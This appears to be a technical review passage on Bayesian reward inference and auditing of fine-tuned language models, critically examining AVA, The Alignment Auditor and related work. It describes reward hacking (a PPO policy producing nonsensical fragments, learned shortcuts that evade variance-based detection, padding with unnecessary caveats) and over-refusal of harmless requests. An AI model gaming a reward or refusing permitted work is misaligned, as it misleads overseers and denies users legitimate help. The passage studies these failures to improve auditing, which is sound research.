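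For human comparisons, AVA treats the chosen answer as a demonstration and the rejected answer as something to avoid. The bound that Cai and colleagues derive contains log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the rejected answers, but their training objective replaces it with −log p. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 improves the first expression by 0.009 and the second by 2.3, so training keeps pushing p down long after doing so has almost no effect on the bound. An extra term trains the model to give the chosen answer a higher mean reward than the rejected one, much as in ordinary reward modeling. AVRIL's objective already differed from the ELBO, and these changes move AVA's further from it.

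The table shows how often each reward model scored the chosen answer higher. Preference Transformer is a rival method that also gives rewards to intermediate steps.

| Task and starting model | Bradley–Terry | Preference Transformer | AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-2 | 70.02% | 70.26% | 70.27% |
| Harmlessness, BART | 68.96% | 71.32% | 72.30% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-2 | 69.39% | 71.37% | 72.37% |
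| Helpfulness, BART | 67.56% | 72.37% | 74.84% |
| Summaries, GPT-2 | 59.27% | 59.31% | 61.79% |
| Summaries, BART | 59.27% | 56.91% | 64.31% |

AVA is ahead in every row, but its lead over the better rival ranges from 0.01 to about 5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues report no measure of variation or significance tests. On 2,000 comparisons, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about one percentage point.

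Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the prior and the consistency term, average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 64.8%, slightly below Bradley–Terry, which suggests that these terms help. However, these published results look unreliable. There are two pairs of variants in which each variant trains differently from its partner but has the same accuracy to two decimal places in five of the six columns. One pair includes the version of AVA that learns only from chosen answers. They highlight that this version sometimes does best of all, but its figures almost duplicate those of a variant that does use the rejected answers.

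They then used the GPT-2 reward models to train Llama-2-7B-chat with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On the helpfulness task, the model trained with AVA's reward beat the one trained with a Bradley–Terry reward in 1.8% of comparisons, lost in 1.0% and tied in 97.2%. With 1,000 prompts, that would be 18 wins and 10 losses, and a split at least this uneven happens by chance about one time in five. The AVA-trained model won 9.2% and lost 9.1% of comparisons on harmlessness, and won 18.5% and lost 15.2% on summaries. The many ties suggest that the choice of reward model made little difference to the final answers.

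AVA had its clearest success when Cai and colleagues trained the language model directly on demonstrations from the Alpaca-GPT-4 data set, without a separate reward model. It beat supervised fine-tuning by 58.1% to 34.7%. The margin was smaller on mathematics, at 47.0% to 43.3%.

None of these results tests the posterior, because the accuracies compare mean rewards and PPO maximises them, without using the standard deviations. Cai and colleagues take the higher win rates as a sign of less reward hacking, but they did not measure it, for example by tracking an independent score during training.

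### Auditing a detoxified model

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use a reward posterior to study a model that someone has already trained. From the outputs of a model before and after fine-tuning, they infer what the fine-tuning rewarded. To test the idea, they needed a model whose reward they knew, so they made one:

1. They fine-tuned small language models with PPO to write continuations that a toxicity classifier scores as harmless. The classifier's score is the true reward that the audit should recover.
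2. For each prompt, they collected one continuation of about 20 tokens from the detoxified model and one from the original.
3. They averaged the language model's internal embeddings over each continuation, scaled every dimension to mean 0 and variance 1 on the training texts, and kept these features φ fixed.
4. They assumed a linear reward θ·φ, with independent normal priors on the weights θ. The Bradley–Terry model gives the likelihood, with the detoxified model's text as the preferred one in every pair.
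5. They fitted a mean-field Gaussian to the posterior by maximising the ELBO.
6. They repeated step 5 over five equal batches of pairs, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.
7. They used the posterior mean as the reward to retrain the original model with PPO.

Nobody compared the texts in these pairs, so it may seem strange to use a model of human preferences. A derivation by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, explains why it is reasonable. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/β) and rescales. Given two answers x and y to the same prompt, one from each model, the probability that x came from the trained model is therefore

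1 / (1 + exp( −(R(x) − R(y))/β )),

because the scaling constant cancels. This is the Bradley–Terry formula. It is exact if PPO found the best policy, which it usually does only approximately. The formula also shows what the audit can recover. The inferred reward explains any systematic difference between the two models, including accidental side effects of training such as a change of style.

The inferred reward scored the detoxified model's text higher in 75.2% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Before detoxification, the smaller models that Bou and colleagues studied wrote toxic continuations for roughly 12% to 26% of high-risk prompts. A reward that detected only those continuations and did no better than chance on the other pairs would be accurate at most about 63% of the time. The reward must therefore also reflect smaller differences,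 either in the degree of toxicity or in something else that training changed.

More direct evidence comes from using the reward to classify single texts as toxic or not, which gave an AUC of 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.92 for the larger. The fit used only the knowledge of which model wrote which text, not toxicity labels, so the audit recovered much of the true objective. Results were weaker on a second task, with a reward for helpfulness, where accuracy on pairs was about 73% and the AUC was 0.70 for both models.

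### A contraction that the data cannot prevent

Bou and colleagues measure non-identifiability by the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which for a mean-field Gaussian is the sum of the logs of the weights' variances. They treat a steady fall over the rounds as evidence that their method reduces non-identifiability, and say that a rise would be a sign of conflicting data.

But the log-determinant has to fall, whatever the data. Setting the derivative of the ELBO to zero gives the variance σᵢ² of each weight:

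1/σᵢ² = 1/τᵢ² + α² Σ Δφᵢ² E_q[ P(1 − P) ].

Here τᵢ² is the variance before the round, α is a fixed scale, Δφᵢ is the difference in feature i between the two texts of a pair, and P is the predicted probability that the detoxified model's text is preferred. The sum runs over the pairs in the round. Every term is zero or positive, so a correctly fitted round cannot increase a variance.

Conflicting data would make the posterior contract even faster. If someone tossed a coin to choose the preferred text in each pair, the predictions would stay near P = 0.5, where P(1 − P) is 0.25, compared with only 0.09 at P = 0.9. The posterior would then contract around meaningless weights.

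The contraction also looks different when divided by the number of weights. The table is based on the assumption that the features are the models' full hidden states, which have 2,048 dimensions in the smaller Llama model and 4,096 in the larger.

| | 1 billion, single round | 1 billion, five rounds | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.760 | 0.752 | 0.773 |
| AUC for toxicity of single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 | 0.916 |
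| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 | −1,285 |
| Log-determinant per dimension | −0.10 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Typical standard deviation of a weight | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Bou and colleagues say that the drop in log-determinant from −196 to −897 shows that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability". The drop means that a typical weight's standard deviation falls from 0.95 to 0.80. If the prior standard deviation was 1, most of the prior uncertainty about that weight remains. They also take the larger model's lower log-determinant as a sign that its reward is easier to identify. But its posterior is wider per dimension than the smaller model's, and its log-determinant is lower only because it sums over twice as many weights.

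The mean-field family makes the contraction look even larger, because it understates the overall volume of uncertainty when the weights are correlated, as in the two-action example. Embedding dimensions are usually correlated, so the effect could be large here.

### One round or five

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five batches, because the product of the likelihoods is the same. The variance formula also gives nearly the same result either way, because the contributions of the rounds add up. The means can differ, since a mean-field posterior discards the correlations between weights after each round. If the single-round run had used all the pairs, its log-determinant should have ended close to −897.

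Bou and colleagues do not specify how many pairs the single-round run used, but the log-determinants are fairly consistent with it using a fifth of the five-round run's data. With a prior variance of 1 and identical dimensions, a log-determinant of −196 means that the data added 0.10 to each weight's prior precision of 1. Five times as much data would add 0.50, giving a log-determinant of −833, not far from the reported −897. However, Bou and colleagues report that accuracy on pairs rose over the rounds, yet the single-round run is slightly more accurate than the five-round run, so the runs may differ in some other way.

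Neither possibility is evidence that sequential updating itself helps. If the single round used a fifth of the pairs, the comparison shows the effect of more data. If it used all of them, the two runs should have given nearly the same result, and the difference must come from the path the optimiser took.

### Uncertainty as distance from the data

The audit also uses the posterior to flag texts whose inferred reward is unreliable. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and its Mahalanobis distance from the training data, which accounts for the spread of each feature. They say this confirms that the model is aware of its own uncertainty.

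The correlation follows almost entirely from the form of the model. With a linear reward and a mean-field Gaussian, the variance of a text's reward is

σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + … .

The features have mean 0 and variance 1, so the squared Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations between features, is φ₁² + φ₂² + … . The two sums differ only in the factors σᵢ². Before training, the factors are equal, so the correlation is exactly 1. For independent normal features, the correlation is still 0.989 when the factors vary by about 15% around their mean. A reward fitted to labels chosen by coin toss could therefore also pass this test.

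*RewardUQ* shows the same point in a different linear model. Its Bayesian linear head keeps the correlations between weights and gives a text's reward a standard deviation of √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the text's embedding and H is built from the differences between embeddings in the training pairs. To save computation, the method leaves out the factors in H that depend on the fitted reward, so the uncertainty doesn't depend on which answers people preferred.

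High uncertainty far from the data is still a useful property, and many neural networks lack it. Bou and colleagues tested it by inserting irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checking whether the audit could identify the outputs from those prompts. The variance of the reward achieved an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the posterior mean reward and only about 0.56 for the toxicity classifier. But the toxicity classifier is a weak baseline, since irrelevant keywords need not make a text more toxic. Distance from the training data would be a fairer baseline. Given the correlation of 0.989, it would probably do about as well as the variance, without any inferred reward.

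The test also covers only keywords that make a text unusual. If a keyword had appeared mostly in the detoxified model's outputs during training, and the reward had therefore learned to rely on it, its features would differ a lot within pairs. By the variance formula, their weights would then become more certain. The variance would be low for the shortcuts the reward had learned, so an auditor looking for high variance would miss them. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a model relying on a shortcut will be overconfident.

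### Calibration figures that do not fit together

Bou and colleagues describe the inferred objective as well calibrated. For the five-round run, they report a pairwise Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.053, which is too low for an accuracy of 75.2%. Each wrong prediction gives the correct answer a probability of at most 0.5, so its squared error is at least 0.25. With 24.8% of predictions wrong, the Brier score must be at least 0.062. The other four pairwise Brier scores in the paper's tables are also lower than their accuracies allow.

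A likely explanation is that the two figures use different probabilities. Bou and colleagues mention Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted logistic curve before calibration is measured. If the detoxified text always comes first in a pair, the correct answer is always "first", and the curve can produce a good calibration score by moving every probability towards 1. *RewardUQ* avoids this problem by including every pair in both orders.

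The unscaled predictions seem overconfident. Their median entropy falls from about 0.2 in the first round, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, to nearly zero by the third. A calibrated model that is right 75% of the time can be almost certain about half the pairs only if it performs at chance on the other half.

The posterior over weights could be wrong even if its predictions on pairs were well calibrated. The interval count described earlier would test the posterior, and it would take unusually little computation here. Simulating an expert only requires drawing weights from the prior and sampling new labels for the existing pairs using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, with no planning or retraining of language models.

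### Retraining with the inferred reward

The last stage of the audit tests the reward by optimising it. With the posteriors from rounds 2 to 5, PPO reduced the original model's toxicity about as much as it did with the classifier itself as the reward. Training with the round 1 posterior led to reward hacking. Given a toxic prompt, the trained model wrote fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. The published examples from round 2 on are fluent, but they cover only two prompts per round.

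This supports the inferred reward, since optimisation tends to expose errors that tests on existing texts miss. Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the posterior's contraction. But PPO used only the posterior mean, so smaller variances cannot have helped directly. After round 2 the mean was based on twice as many pairs, which may fully explain the improvement. Training PPO on an ordinary logistic regression fitted to the same pairs would show whether the posterior contributed anything.

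A better use of the posterior would be to apply Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic score, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, in round 1. The fragments are probably far from the training texts, so their variance should be high. The penalty might therefore have prevented the hacking without more data.

### From embedding dimensions to readable objectives

Bou and colleagues call their linear reward interpretable, but its weights apply to embedding dimensions that are unnamed, as the image-network outputs in Bayesian REX are. They could tell the reward measured toxicity because they already had a toxicity classifier to compare it with. Someone auditing a model with an unknown objective would have to interpret thousands of weights without such a classifier.

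They acknowledge that a linear reward on frozen features is too restrictive for complex behaviour, and that poor features can hide what the model was optimising. They plan to try non-linear rewards such as deep kernels, which are Gaussian processes on features learned by a network. They also suggest priors that set most weights to zero to identify which features matter. This would leave fewer dimensions to interpret, but those dimensions would still be unlabelled.

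Beigi and colleagues have since built a non-linear version of the audit, though without a posterior. Their reward is a transformer with about 100 million parameters. For each prompt, it learns to distinguish the trained model's answer from four answers by the original model. They tested it on Llama-2-7B models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and both favored the same answer in 84% to 88% of pairs. GPT-4 preferred the answers of new policies trained on the inferred rewards to those of the models trained on the true rewards 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

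To interpret this reward, they fit a sparse autoencoder to the activations just before the network's output and use GPT-4o to name the features, following the approach described earlier for reward models. In a model that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, grouped under headings such as restatement and unnecessary caveats. In a model that refused too often, penalising such features during further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. Finding the features requires about 100 to 500 labelled examples of reward hacking, so the auditor must already know roughly what kind of hacking to look for.

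*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* aims to remove that requirement. Its method, Obj-Disco, tracks how a model's behaviour changes during training and breaks the reward down into a few weighted objectives, which are written in plain language and not chosen from a fixed list.

A Laplace approximation would be a fairly easy way to add uncertainty to Beigi and colleagues' method. The last layer of their reward model is linear, so the approximation could give its weights w a Gaussian posterior with covariance Σ. The autoencoder represents each feature by a direction d in the activations, and the feature's effect on the reward is w·d, which would have posterior variance dᵀΣd. An auditor could then see whether the data establish that the language model was rewarded for, say, unnecessary caveats, or whether the sign of that effect is still uncertain. This variance would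 not include uncertainty about the layers below or about whether GPT-4o named the feature correctly.
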